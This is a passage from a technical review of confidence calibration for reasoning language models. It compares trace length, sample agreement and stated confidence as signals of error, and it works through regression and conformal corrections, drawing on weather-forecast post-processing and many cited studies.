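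They then sorted the answers into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group.

| Signal | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR, which adds small random changes to the model's weights | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average entropy of the tokens | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| U-Lens, which reads signs of doubt in the model's internal state | 0.711 | 0.692 |

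Length drops almost to chance by design, because the answers in each group have nearly the same length. But semantic entropy drops by only 0.018, so disagreement among samples contains information that length does not. This is a reason to consider both in a correction.

Braun and colleagues also lengthened traces artificially. They asked Gemma 4 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers without any thinking. They then filled the space for thinking with counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on), up to as high as 20,000, and checked that the model would still give the same answer. The extra tokens were unrelated to the question and could not change whether the answer was right.

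Uncertainty scores summed over all tokens still rose, because each number in the sequence added a little. Scores averaged over tokens moved towards the value for counting, which is very predictable. A correction based on length would similarly lower confidence in an answer just because of padding. Length is useful only when it reflects how the model dealt with the question.

Natural traces contain padding too. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took traces that led to right answers, cut them off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. Across four models and two mathematics tests, the models could still answer correctly without the last 61% to 93% of their reasoning steps, on average. They also prove that rewarding only right answers doesn't push a model to stop at any particular length.

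The amount of padding differs between models. On MATH-500, Zhai and colleagues found that the removable share of a trace averaged 69% for DeepSeek-R1 and 91% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. A long trace may therefore be a weaker sign of an unreliable answer in one model than in another. This is another reason to compare only traces from the same model.

### When the grader is sensitive to length

Length can appear to predict errors because of how researchers grade answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied graders that compare an answer with a reference text. A grader that counts shared words may reject a long, correct answer because many of its words are not in the reference.

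Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 80 of each are right. Length then does not predict correctness, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 24 of the right long answers, it records 80 short and 56 long answers as right. The AUROC of length rises to 0.64, although the answers have not changed. Random grading errors would not cause this rise, and would only pull the AUROC of a useful signal towards 0.5.

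Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders on four datasets and four models. Answer length looked competitive with other signals under graders based on shared words or similar wording, but came last when another language model judged the answers. They had people check 450 answers, and the language model judges agreed best with those people's verdicts. A judge can still be biased, especially if the same model also supplies the confidence estimate.

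This problem concerns answer length, so it affects results on trace length only if the two are related. Althoubi avoided most of it by checking for an exact number or option letter. But on multiple-choice questions, the Gemma models sometimes gave a calculated value instead of a letter. The grader marked these responses wrong, and they tended to be long, so length seems to predict Gemma's errors on those questions somewhat better than it does.

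### What stated confidence already allows for

A model may lower its stated confidence after a long trace without any outside correction. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy and stated confidence on GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA both fell as traces grew longer, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Expected calibration error showed no clear trend up to 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, it rose modestly in the smaller models, while DeepSeek-R1 remained better calibrated, probably because its confidence fell further.

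If a model already states lower confidence on long traces, a correction that ignored this would count the effect of length twice. Suppose a model is right on 90% of answers with short traces and 60% of those with long traces, and its stated confidence averages 95% on the short ones and 75% on the long ones. Accuracy is 30 points lower on long traces, but confidence is already 20 points lower. The right correction would lower confidence by an average of 5 points on short traces and 15 on long ones. Subtracting the full 30-point accuracy gap on long traces would leave 45% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time.

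The stable ECE suggests that confidence may need little correction for length below 10,000 tokens in the models that Zeng and colleagues tested. But the same ECE could also come from underconfidence on short traces and overconfidence on long ones. A direct test is to compare the accuracy of short-trace and long-trace answers with the same stated confidence, say 80%. If both groups are equally accurate, the stated confidence already accounts for length.

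## How can length and disagreement be built into a correction, and does it help?

A logistic regression can combine stated confidence, agreement and trace length into one corrected probability, much as EMOS combines an ensemble's mean and variance into one forecast. There seems to be no published test of a correction that combines all three. The nearest tests suggest that recalibration makes confidence figures much more accurate, but that adding other signals to agreement improves the ranking of answers only a little.

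### The regression

EMOS predicts a quantity such as temperature, so it returns a normal distribution. An answer that is simply right or wrong calls for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *a* + *b* · ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *c* · ln[*A*/(1 − *A*)] + *d* · ln(*L*/*L_B*).

Here *q* is the corrected chance that the most common answer is right, *p* is the average stated confidence of the samples that gave it, and *A* is agreement. *L* is the median trace length of the samples, and *L_B* is the typical length for the same model at thinking budget *B*. The analyst chooses *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to make the outcomes of past graded questions most probable. The formula is Platt scaling of stated confidence when *c* and *d* are zero.

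Confidence and agreement enter the correction as log-odds because equal steps in percentage points can mean very different things. Going from 98% to 99% halves the chance of error, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Length enters as a logarithm, so every doubling counts the same, whether from 500 to 1,000 tokens or from 5,000 to 10,000.

The weight *d* measures how much length matters among answers with the same stated confidence and agreement. If a model already lowers its confidence enough after a long trace, the fitted *d* will be close to zero, so the correction doesn't count the effect of length twice.

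When all samples agree, raw agreement is 100% and its log-odds are infinite, which the regression can't use. A common remedy is to add two imaginary samples, one that agrees and one that doesn't:

*A* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

where *k* of the *n* samples give the most common answer. Six out of six becomes 7/8, or 0.875, and three out of six stays at 0.5. Two out of two becomes only 0.75, while fifty out of fifty becomes 0.98, which makes sense because unanimity among two samples is weak evidence. Stated confidence has the same problem when a model claims to be 100% sure, so the analyst also needs a cap, such as 99%.

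A correction should be fitted with the same number of samples it will use in practice. Del and colleagues found that stated confidence and agreement rank answers more similarly as the number of samples grows, so the best weights for two samples may be wrong for eight.

A correction has to measure length relative to the model's usual length, because some models write more than others. When Braun and colleagues pooled three models' traces on trivia questions, the distribution of lengths had a second peak because the models' usual lengths differed. In Althoubi's experiment, traces on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond averaged 7,219 tokens for Qwen3-32B and 15,083 for Olmo-3-Think-7B, so a 10,000-token trace is long for Qwen and short for Olmo. Traces that hit the token limit need separate treatment because the limit determined their length.

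### A worked case

Suppose the fit gives *a* = −0.6, *b* = 0.5, *c* = 0.6 and *d* = −0.5. A model states 90% confidence, all six of its samples agree, and its traces have the typical length. The log-odds of 0.90 are 2.20, those of 0.875 are 1.95, and the length term is zero. The total is

−0.6 + 0.5 × 2.20 + 0.6 × 1.95 = 1.67,

which converts to a probability of 84%.

If the traces are four times the typical length, ln 4 = 1.39 and the length term is −0.69. The total falls to 0.97, which gives a confidence of 73%. If, in addition, only three of the six samples agree, the agreement term is zero and the total is −0.19, which gives 45%. The table also includes the remaining combination, and the stated confidence is 90% in every cell.

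| Samples that agree | Typical length | Four times typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 of 6 | 62% | 45% |

A user who checks every answer with more than a 25% chance of error would accept the answer at 84% and check the other three. With a map that uses only stated confidence, the user would accept all four or check all four.

With these weights, making a trace four times as long halves the odds that the answer is right, since 4 to the power −0.5 is 1/2. Going from six matching samples to three divides the odds by 7 to the power 0.6, or about 3.2. Disagreement lowers the odds more than length does here, but weights fitted to real data could reverse this.

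The example also shows why a strict threshold is hard to meet. If the model states 99% confidence, all six samples agree and the traces have the typical length, the corrected confidence is 95%. If the traces are a quarter of that length, it is 97%. A user who tolerates only a 2% chance of error would still have to check both answers.

### One fit for all budgets, or one for each?

Weather services usually fit a separate regression for each lead time. The equivalent here is to fit *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* separately for each effort level, which takes 16 coefficients for a model with four levels. A simpler version fits a separate *a* for each level but shares *b*, *c* and *d* across levels, for a total of seven.

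A separate *a* for each level lets the average correction change with the budget. One reason to allow this is that Lacombe and colleagues saw Gemini's judgements of scientific evidence shift as its budget grew. Sharing *c* across levels assumes that agreement means the same thing at every level, which may be false. In gpt-oss-20b, agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort than at low effort, so a shared *c* would be too high for one level and too low for the other.

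An interaction term lets the weight on agreement depend on length. The analyst adds

*e* · ln[*A*/(1 − *A*)] · ln(*L*/*L_B*)

to the regression. If *e* is 0.2 and the other weights stay the same, the weight on agreement rises from 0.6 at typical length to 0.88 at four times that length. In the worked case, the corrected figure for a long trace with six matching samples rises from 73% to 82%, while the figure with three matching samples stays at 45%. The gap between agreement and disagreement grows from 28 points to 37. This is how a correction could act on the idea that disagreement is a stronger warning on long traces. Since the evidence for that idea is indirect, the term is worth keeping only if it improves scores on new questions.

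Each extra coefficient in a correction has to be estimated from data. Even the correction's average level is uncertain when it comes from few graded questions. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error of that level on the log-odds scale is about 1/√(*n* · 0.8 · 0.2), where *n* is the number of questions. With 100 questions this is 0.25, so the 95% range for the true accuracy is 71% to 87%. With 400 questions the range is 76% to 84%. A separate fit for each thinking budget can therefore add more random error than the systematic error it removes.

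Shrinkage is a compromise between separate fits and a pooled one. It moves each budget's weights towards those of the pooled fit, and moves them further when the budget has less data:

shrunk weight = [*n*/(*n* + *m*)] · own weight + [*m*/(*n* + *m*)] · pooled weight.

*n* is the number of graded questions at that budget and *m* sets the strength of the shrinkage. Suppose the weight on length is −0.9 in the budget's own fit and −0.5 in the pooled fit, and *m* is 300. The shrunk weight is −0.6 with 100 questions and −0.8 with 900. The analyst can choose *m* by setting aside parts of the fitting data in turn and seeing which value gives the best predictions on them.

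A blunter safeguard is to allow the correction only to lower confidence. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which presents a method for training open models to make decisions, fitted a separate temperature for each type of question. Because these temperatures did not always suit the final benchmark, it replaced any value below 1, which would have raised the model's confidence, with 1. For a safety decision, too little confidence is usually better than too much, since it leads to extra checks instead of missed errors.

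### Splitting the data by question

An analyst has to test the correction on questions that were not used to fit it. Samples of the same question share its difficulty and often contain the same mistake. If some are used for fitting and others for testing, the regression has in effect been fitted to the test outcomes, and the test is too easy.

The regression above uses one row per question, which makes it easy to keep each question's samples together. Treating every sample as a separate row would also overestimate the amount of data. If each question has *m* samples whose correctness has correlation ρ, *N* samples carry about as much information as *N*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With 400 questions, eight samples each and a correlation of 0.6, the 3,200 samples are worth about 615 independent ones, so money is better spent on grading new questions than on drawing more samples for old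 ones.

To calculate margins of error, Althoubi drew whole problems at random instead of single samples, so the margins account for the dependence between samples from the same problem. The typical length *L_B* and the shrinkage strength should come from the fitting questions alone, and reworded versions of one question should stay on the same side of the split.

### What simpler corrections need

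The full correction is worth using only if it outperforms several others that require less. The table compares what each requires. The numbers of graded questions are rough estimates based on the margins of error above.

| Correction | Fitted weights | Graded questions | Answers per new question | Information about thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one map | 2 | A few hundred | 1 | None |
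| Stated confidence, one map per budget | 2 per budget | A few hundred per budget | 1 | Effort setting |
| Agreement, uncorrected | 0 | None to use, some to check it | 5 or more | None |
| Agreement, one map | 2 | A few hundred | 5 or more | None |
| Confidence and length | 3 per budget | A few hundred per budget | 1 | Effort setting and token count |
| Confidence, agreement and length | 4 per budget | A few hundred per budget, or fewer with shrinkage | 2 or more | Effort setting and token count |

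None of these corrections needs the text of the trace. The full correction with six samples takes about six times as much compute per question as a single-answer correction.

In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared one Platt map per task with a set of local maps, each fitted to a group of similar cases, for correcting confidence scores derived from token probabilities. They tested 14 models on fixing bugs, patching security holes and acting on reviewers' comments. Local maps produced better-calibrated scores, mainly on reviewers' comments and less so on bugs and security holes. Because the groups reflected the content of the code, the result supports conditional correction in general but doesn't show that thinking length is a good condition to use.

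They avoided isotonic regression and simple binning, which are more flexible and tend to overfit small sets of questions. The same concern applies to a correction that bins answers by length and agreement. Each bin's estimate depends only on the questions in that bin, whereas logistic regression uses every graded question to estimate each weight.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, found that agreement among sampled answers was the most reliable signal it tested and was well calibrated without a fitted correction. The full correction would have little to fix in models like the ones it tested. But GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA was about 40 points above its accuracy, so a user has to grade some answers to find out whether agreement is well calibrated in their case.

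Combining stated confidence with thinking length takes the least compute of any correction that uses information about the trace. *SELFDOUBT* tested the sum of the two in 21 runs, with seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The sum had an average AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.745 for stated confidence alone and 0.696 for length alone. On the nine runs with closed models, which returned only summaries of their thinking, the sum reached 0.788 and stated confidence 0.742.

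Semantic entropy over ten samples had a lower AUROC, 0.741, and took about ten times as much compute. But it scored 0.899, compared with 0.879 for the sum, on a measure of how accurate the accepted answers are as the threshold varies. The better correction may therefore depend on the user's threshold.

A user who can make two calls to the model could use the second to have it reread its trace and judge the answer, instead of sampling another answer. Del and colleagues tested three prompts for this judgement. In mathematics, the best prompt had an AUROC of 0.738, while confidence combined with agreement over two samples reached 0.842. A second sample also seemed more useful in other subjects, although the sets of tasks for those subjects differed somewhat between the two tests. The three prompts' AUROCs in mathematics ranged from 0.676 to 0.738 even though the model read the same traces each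 time, so a correction fitted with one prompt may not suit another.

### Corrections fitted at each effort level

The closest existing counterpart to a fit for each lead time deals with numerical estimates. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. They took 100 questions from each of four datasets, which covered personality, American health, global health, and jobs. Nine of the models ran at low, medium and high effort where the setting was available.

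The models gave an estimate and a 95% interval for each question. Across models and effort levels, the intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Hobor and colleagues corrected them with conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of an interval from the size of past errors. For each combination of model, effort level and dataset, they used 30% of the answers to fit the correction and the rest to test it. It has three steps:

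1. For each fitting question, divide the error of the estimate by the width of the stated interval: *s* = |*y* − *ŷ*|/(*u* − *l*), where *y* is the truth, *ŷ* the estimate, and *l* and *u* the ends of the interval.
2. Sort these ratios and take the one at position (*n* + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, where *n* is the number of fitting questions. Call it *s\**.
3. For each new question, replace the stated interval with *ŷ* ± *s\** · (*u* − *l*).

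If a model's intervals are centred on its estimates and have the right width, *s\** will be about 0.5, which leaves them unchanged. If *s\** is 2.5, the interval around an estimate of 40% widens from 35–45% to 15–65%.

After the correction, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations. This is strong evidence that the overconfidence was systematic enough to correct, at least on new questions from the same dataset. However, the correction also widens the intervals, and a range from 15% to 65% may be well calibrated but too wide to be much use.

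The fits also used little data. Each dataset had 100 questions, of which at most 30 were available for fitting. With 30 ratios, the position in step 2 is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the single largest error sets the width of every new interval. With 18 or fewer, the position is beyond the end of the list and no finite interval has the guarantee. Hobor and colleagues flagged groups with fewer than 15 fitting answers, so a group with 15 to 18 would be too small but not flagged.

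Conformal prediction in this form multiplies every stated width by the same number. It resembles an EMOS with no constant term, in which the corrected spread depends entirely on the raw spread. If large errors are no more likely with a model's wide intervals than with its narrow ones, the correction can still reach 95% coverage on average by making some intervals far too wide and leaving others too narrow.

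More reasoning effort did not consistently help. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high, but Claude Opus 4.5's stayed near 23% throughout. Across all the reasoning models, intervals became wider at higher effort, but coverage did not change significantly.

Missing answers made some comparisons misleading. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its budget of 2,000 tokens and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions. Those it did answer tended to be easier, so its median errors of 6% at low effort and 24% at high effort don't show that thinking did harm. An analyst who fits a separate correction for each budget should compare the budgets on the same questions and report how many went unanswered.

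Since coverage hardly varied with effort on average, a single correction for all three levels might have worked about as well here. It would have been fitted to up to three times as many answers, though to the same questions.

### Does length add anything to agreement?

Althoubi comes closest to testing length and disagreement together. The study used a weighted sum of six signals to predict which answers were right: a probe, the entropy of the answer's tokens, their log-probability, trace length, agreement and the number of hedging expressions. Althoubi fitted the weights on MATH-500 and then compared the sum with agreement alone.

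The sum raised the AUROC by an average of 0.0118 over all five benchmarks, including MATH-500. On the four benchmarks not used in the fit, the average change was −0.0003. The table gives the results for each model. A positive weight on length means that a shorter trace counts in an answer's favour. The signals are scaled so that the weights within a row can be compared.

| Model | Weight on length | Weight on agreement | Change in AUROC on the four other benchmarks |
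|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | −0.015 | 1.018 | +0.028 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.218 | 1.149 | −0.017 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.236 | 1.068 | +0.014 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.172 | 0.830 | +0.030 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.113 | 1.943 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.292 | 1.970 | −0.014 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.154 | 1.573 | −0.002 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.542 | 1.311 | −0.039 |

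The average change was almost zero, but three of the four models that reasoned did better with the sum, by 0.014 to 0.030, while all four of the others did worse. Length does not seem to explain the gains, since Qwen3-8B improved by 0.028 with almost no weight on length, and the model with the most weight on length worsened the most. In the models that reasoned, agreement had the largest weight and the probe had the second largest. These are single fits without margins of error, so the pattern could be partly chance.

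This result counts against adding length to agreement, but it isn't conclusive. The six signals did not include the confidence a model states alongside its answer. The sum was also fitted on mathematics and then tested on other benchmarks, half of them multiple-choice, whereas a weather service would refit for each setting. The comparison with agreement used AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the sum gave better probabilities.

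Braun and colleagues' results leave more room for a gain. In their tests, length had an AUROC of 0.686, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.660 among answers of similar length. If both signals are roughly normally distributed among right answers and among wrong ones, each AUROC corresponds to a separation of √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The separations are 0.69 and 0.58, which combine to √(0.69² + 0.58²) = 0.90, or an AUROC of about 0.74. That would be 0.05 better than length alone and 0.06 better than semantic entropy alone, which had an AUROC of 0.678 over answers of all lengths.

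This estimate is only a guide because it rests on averages over several models and datasets. It may differ from Althoubi's result because agreement was a much stronger signal there, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 across all five benchmarks. When agreement already separates most right answers from wrong ones, adding length helps less.

Length also adds less to a correction when another input already reflects it. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what is detected by a method that discards reasoning chains with low token probabilities is length. If token probabilities replace stated confidence in the correction, the weight on length will therefore probably be smaller and less stable.

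### Weighted votes

Althoubi tested whether confidence signals also help choose between a model's answers, by giving each of eight samples a vote in proportion to a confidence signal. Six weightings each used one signal from a different family, and a seventh used the fitted sum. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this made 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote.

None of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement after adjustment for the number of tests. Before that adjustment, five were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points on the 90 AIME problems and 0.15 points on the 500 MATH-500 problems.

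Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. They rarely differed because an answer with fewer votes wins only if its average weight is high enough to make up the gap. If five samples give one answer and three give another, the three need an average weight more than 5/3 times as large to win. Confidence of 95% on the three and 80% on the five would not be enough, because 3 × 0.95 is 2.85 and 5 × 0.80 is 4.

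The correction estimates how far to trust the answer that the vote selects. In the worked case, a long trace and disagreement lower confidence from 90% to 45% without changing the answer. The failure of weighted votes is therefore a reason not to expect more right answers from these signals, but it is little evidence about whether they can identify answers to check.

### Better calibration with the same ranking

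A correction can make probabilities far more accurate without improving AUROC. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers with short traces, of which 80 are right, and 85% confidence in each of 100 answers with long traces, of which 50 are right. Its ECE is 25 points. A correction that returns 80% for the short traces and 50% for the long ones reduces the ECE to zero. The AUROC is 0.66 before and after, because the short-trace answers still rank above the long-trace ones.

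Length adds nothing in this example, since a map from stated confidence alone could return the same 80% and 50%. Length and agreement improve the ranking only when they reorder some answers and the new order is right more often. The weights in the worked case give 78% to an answer with 80% stated confidence, six matching samples and a typical trace, and 45% to the answer with 90% stated confidence, three matching samples and a long trace. The first answer therefore moves above the second.

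Using a separate map for each thinking budget can change how answers from different budgets rank by confidence, but it keeps the order of answers within each budget. It therefore can't improve the ranking for a user who always runs the model at the same budget.

Several results show calibration improving more than ranking. In the test by Hao and colleagues, Platt scaling halved a Llama model's ECE without changing how its answers ranked by confidence. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that a combination of signals had an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement, but the two correlated almost equally with correctness.

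*TRACE* (2026) compared a confidence score from a single answer with a version that adds a fitted correction. Over four sets of questions, the correction lowered ECE from 0.059 to 0.013, and it remained stable as the share of data used for calibration varied from 5% to 50%. AUROC rose from 0.830 to 0.877 when the four sets were pooled. Among answers of similar length, it rose by at most 0.011, averaged over the sets. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from distinguishing easy sets from hard ones.

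Whether better calibration is enough depends on how the user decides what to check. In the example with 200 answers, a user who checks anything with more than a 40% chance of error would accept every answer before the correction, because the stated confidences are 95% and 85%. After the correction, the same user would check the 100 long-trace answers and catch 50 of the 70 errors. But a user who has time to check only 100 answers would choose those with the lowest confidence, which are the same 100 with or without the correction.

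## What goes wrong when the model, the questions or the budget change?

A correction fitted under one set of conditions can make confidence less accurate under another, because the model's errors may differ. These conditions include the model version, kind of question, thinking budget, prompt and sampling settings. Trace length carries over to new questions less well than agreement between samples does, and some other signals reverse direction after new training. The most dependable remedy is to rerun a fixed set of graded questions on each new model version, much as weather services rerun a new model on past dates.

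### What weather services do after an upgrade

In the earlier example of an airport where forecasts are regularly too cold, the correction adds 2 °C. If a model upgrade removes the cold bias, the old correction makes every forecast 2 °C too warm until someone refits it. According to *Preface* (Hemri, Lerch and colleagues, 2020), all the forecasts used for fitting would ideally come from a single model version that stays in use. Weather services, however, upgrade their models regularly.

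A weather service can rebuild its training data by running the new model on past dates to produce "reforecasts". *Addressing model uncertainty through statistical post-processing using reforecasts* (Hamill, 2011) estimates how much computing this would take for a service that already makes 700 runs a week (50 ensemble members, twice a day).

| Reforecasts | Extra runs per week | Extra computing |
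|---|---|---|
| 20 past years, 5 members, once a week | 100 | 14% |
| 30 past years, 10 members, once a day | 2,100 | 300% |
| 30 past years, 50 members, twice a day | 21,000 | 3,000% |

Hamill considers the smallest set manageable and the largest impractical for any service. Forecasts for past decades start from poorer observations, so their errors tend to be larger than those of today's forecasts. A correction fitted on them, even on a large set, may therefore overstate the uncertainty of a current forecast.

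A sliding training window, like the 40 days that Gneiting and colleagues used, takes much less work, and 40 days after an upgrade all its data come from the new model. But a short window contains few cases, so the coefficients can jump from one day to the next. Noisier forecasts need longer windows. For temperature, *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018) settled on 40 days for forecasts one day ahead and 200 days for forecasts ten days ahead.

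Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, tested whether corrections to temperature forecasts work better when fitted on recent data or on more data. They used forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for 15 stations in and around the Alps and on the plains to the north. In March 2016, an upgrade gave the Centre's ensemble a finer grid, which changed the height of the model's terrain. Corrections fitted on several years of data typically scored 3% to 5% better than those fitted on a 40-day window, and they usually still scored better when most of their data came from before the upgrade.

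The advantage disappeared only at the five mountain stations, in the two years after the upgrade. It returned in a later test period, when the training data included forecasts from both versions. The advantage probably disappeared because a finer grid changes the model's terrain most in the mountains, so the old errors were least relevant there. Old data are therefore worth keeping when an upgrade changes the errors only a little, but the service has to find out where it changed them a lot.

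*Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2019) proposes using a linearised version of the weather model to calculate directly how an upgrade changes the correction. This could reduce the need for reforecasts, and it worked for forecasts up to four days ahead in a simplified setting. It requires the model's equations, so an outside user of a language model could not use this method.

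### New kinds of questions

The same trace length can mean different things on different questions. The table shows Althoubi's results for Qwen3-8B with thinking on.

| Questions | Average tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 4,896 | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 5,251 | 95.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 9,458 | 62.8% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 10,376 | 89.6% |
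| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 16,058 | 72.2% |

The model wrote about as much on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond as on the mathematics questions in AMC, but its accuracy was 27 points lower. A length-based correction fitted on mathematics would therefore assign far too much confidence to the science answers.

Length also became worse at ranking answers. Althoubi compared each signal's AUROC on MATH-500 with its AUROC on the other four benchmarks pooled, in eight combinations of model and thinking mode.

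| Signal | Change in AUROC away from MATH-500 | Cases in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | −0.220 to −0.079 | 8 of 8 |
| Agreement | −0.167 to +0.007 | 7 of 8 |
| Probe | −0.211 to +0.152 | 6 of 8 |
| Log-probability | −0.013 to +0.146 | at most 2 of 8 |

Thinking length doesn't always become a weaker signal on new questions. Its highest AUROC in the study, 0.965, came on AMC, which is also open-ended mathematics. Much of the loss probably comes from the two multiple-choice benchmarks, where lengths vary less and lucky guesses limit how well any signal can work. Pooling benchmarks with different typical lengths may also have affected the result. Length may therefore remain nearly as useful when a user moves from one set of mathematics problems to another, but it could become much less useful if they move to science questions.

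Refitting can't fully fix this. It can change how much thinking length adjusts the confidence, but if length no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, the best weight on it is close to zero.

Some signals change even more. The entropy of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.803 for Olmo-3-Think-32B on AIME, but 0.389 for the same model on MATH-500, which is worse than chance. The entropy over the eight sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model. This favours disagreement among answers over token-level signals when the questions may change.

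### A different model

Althoubi also fitted the weighted sum of six signals on one family of models and applied it to another. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on the four benchmarks that were not used for fitting.

| Fitted on | Applied to Gemma-3 | Applied to Olmo-3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148 | 0.343 | 0.142 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264 | 0.097 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189 | 0.097 | 0.099 |

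On Olmo-3, the correction fitted on Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the one fitted on Olmo-3 itself. It ranked the answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.870. It could probably still be used to choose the lowest-ranked tenth of answers for checking, but not to accept every answer with a confidence above 95%.

Qwen3's correction worked as well on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own, so moving a correction to another model is not always harmful. But a user could not have predicted from the raw signals whether Qwen3's correction would work. Grading some of Olmo-3's answers would have shown this.

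Althoubi did not isolate the cause of the failure. Length may be one cause, since Gemma-3-12B averaged 859 tokens per answer on MATH-500 and Olmo-3-Think-7B averaged 6,105. If a correction keeps Gemma's typical length as its reference, an ordinary Olmo trace is about seven times the reference length. With the length weight from the previous section's worked case, that would cut confidence from 84% to 67%. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because Gemma-3's correction did no worse on Qwen3 than on Gemma-3 itself, and Qwen3-8B also writes long traces when it thinks. However, half of the Qwen3 results came from runs with thinking off, so length may still be part of the explanation.

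### Thinking switched on or off

Turning thinking on can change a correction's weights in the same model. In Qwen3-8B, the weight on the log-probability of the answer was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with it on. Among otherwise similar answers, a more confident final token therefore raised the corrected confidence without thinking and lowered it with thinking. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative in both modes, but much further below zero with thinking on (−0.379) than off (−0.080).

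Althoubi attributes the reversal to a model with thinking on settling on an answer before it writes the final token. The token's probability then reflects how strongly the trace favored that answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. The evidence for the reversal is weak because each weight comes from a single fit with no margin of error. A negative weight also doesn't mean that log-probability predicts errors by itself, since the same fit included agreement and four other signals.

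The weight on agreement changed more, falling from 1.943 with thinking off to 1.018 with it on. Suppose these weights act on log-odds, and an answer would have 80% confidence at average agreement. If its agreement is one standard deviation above average, its confidence rises to 96.5% with the thinking-off weight and 91.7% with the thinking-on weight. With thinking on, a user who checks answers with more than a 5% chance of error would skip this one if the correction still used the thinking-off weight, but would check it if the correction used the thinking-on weight. The scale of each signal may differ between the two modes, so these figures only illustrate the size of the problem.

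### New training for the same model

A developer can also change how confidence behaves by training the same base model differently. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems:

- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate correct traces from a larger model.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded it for right final answers.
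- On-policy distillation had it write its own traces and match the larger model's token probabilities on them.

Li and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities before, during and after the model's thinking. They tested whether confidence before thinking predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. They also tested whether a vote among only the 10% of traces with the highest confidence after thinking was more accurate than a vote among all traces. The table shows averages over four mathematics tests.

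| Version | AUROC before thinking | Accuracy, all traces vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The three trained versions had similar accuracy when all traces voted, but their confidence was useful at different stages. After reinforcement learning, confidence before thinking was worse than chance on all four tests, while confidence in finished traces helped pick out right answers. After distillation, it was the other way round.

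A signal with an AUROC of 0.320 is still informative, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.680, better than in any other version. But a correction fitted on the original model would use the signal in the wrong direction and lower confidence on the problems the model was more likely to solve.

The signal also changed within a trace. In the distilled model, right traces began with higher confidence than wrong ones, but later the wrong ones had higher confidence. In the model trained by reinforcement learning, right and wrong traces had similar confidence at first and then diverged. Li and colleagues used this pattern to choose which part of the trace to measure. For the reinforcement-learning model, they used only the last 40% of each trace, and a vote among the most confident 5% of traces scored 63.5%, 6.1 points above the ordinary majority vote. They chose these ranges using one of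 the four tests, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

This evidence comes from one small model tested on mathematics, and token probabilities may react differently from stated confidence. It still shows that the version number matters, because the same correction can help one version of a model and harm another with nearly the same accuracy.

### Changed budgets and shorter traces

A lower thinking budget can cut off the longest traces before the model answers. The questions it still answers are easier on average, which distorts any correction fitted on them.

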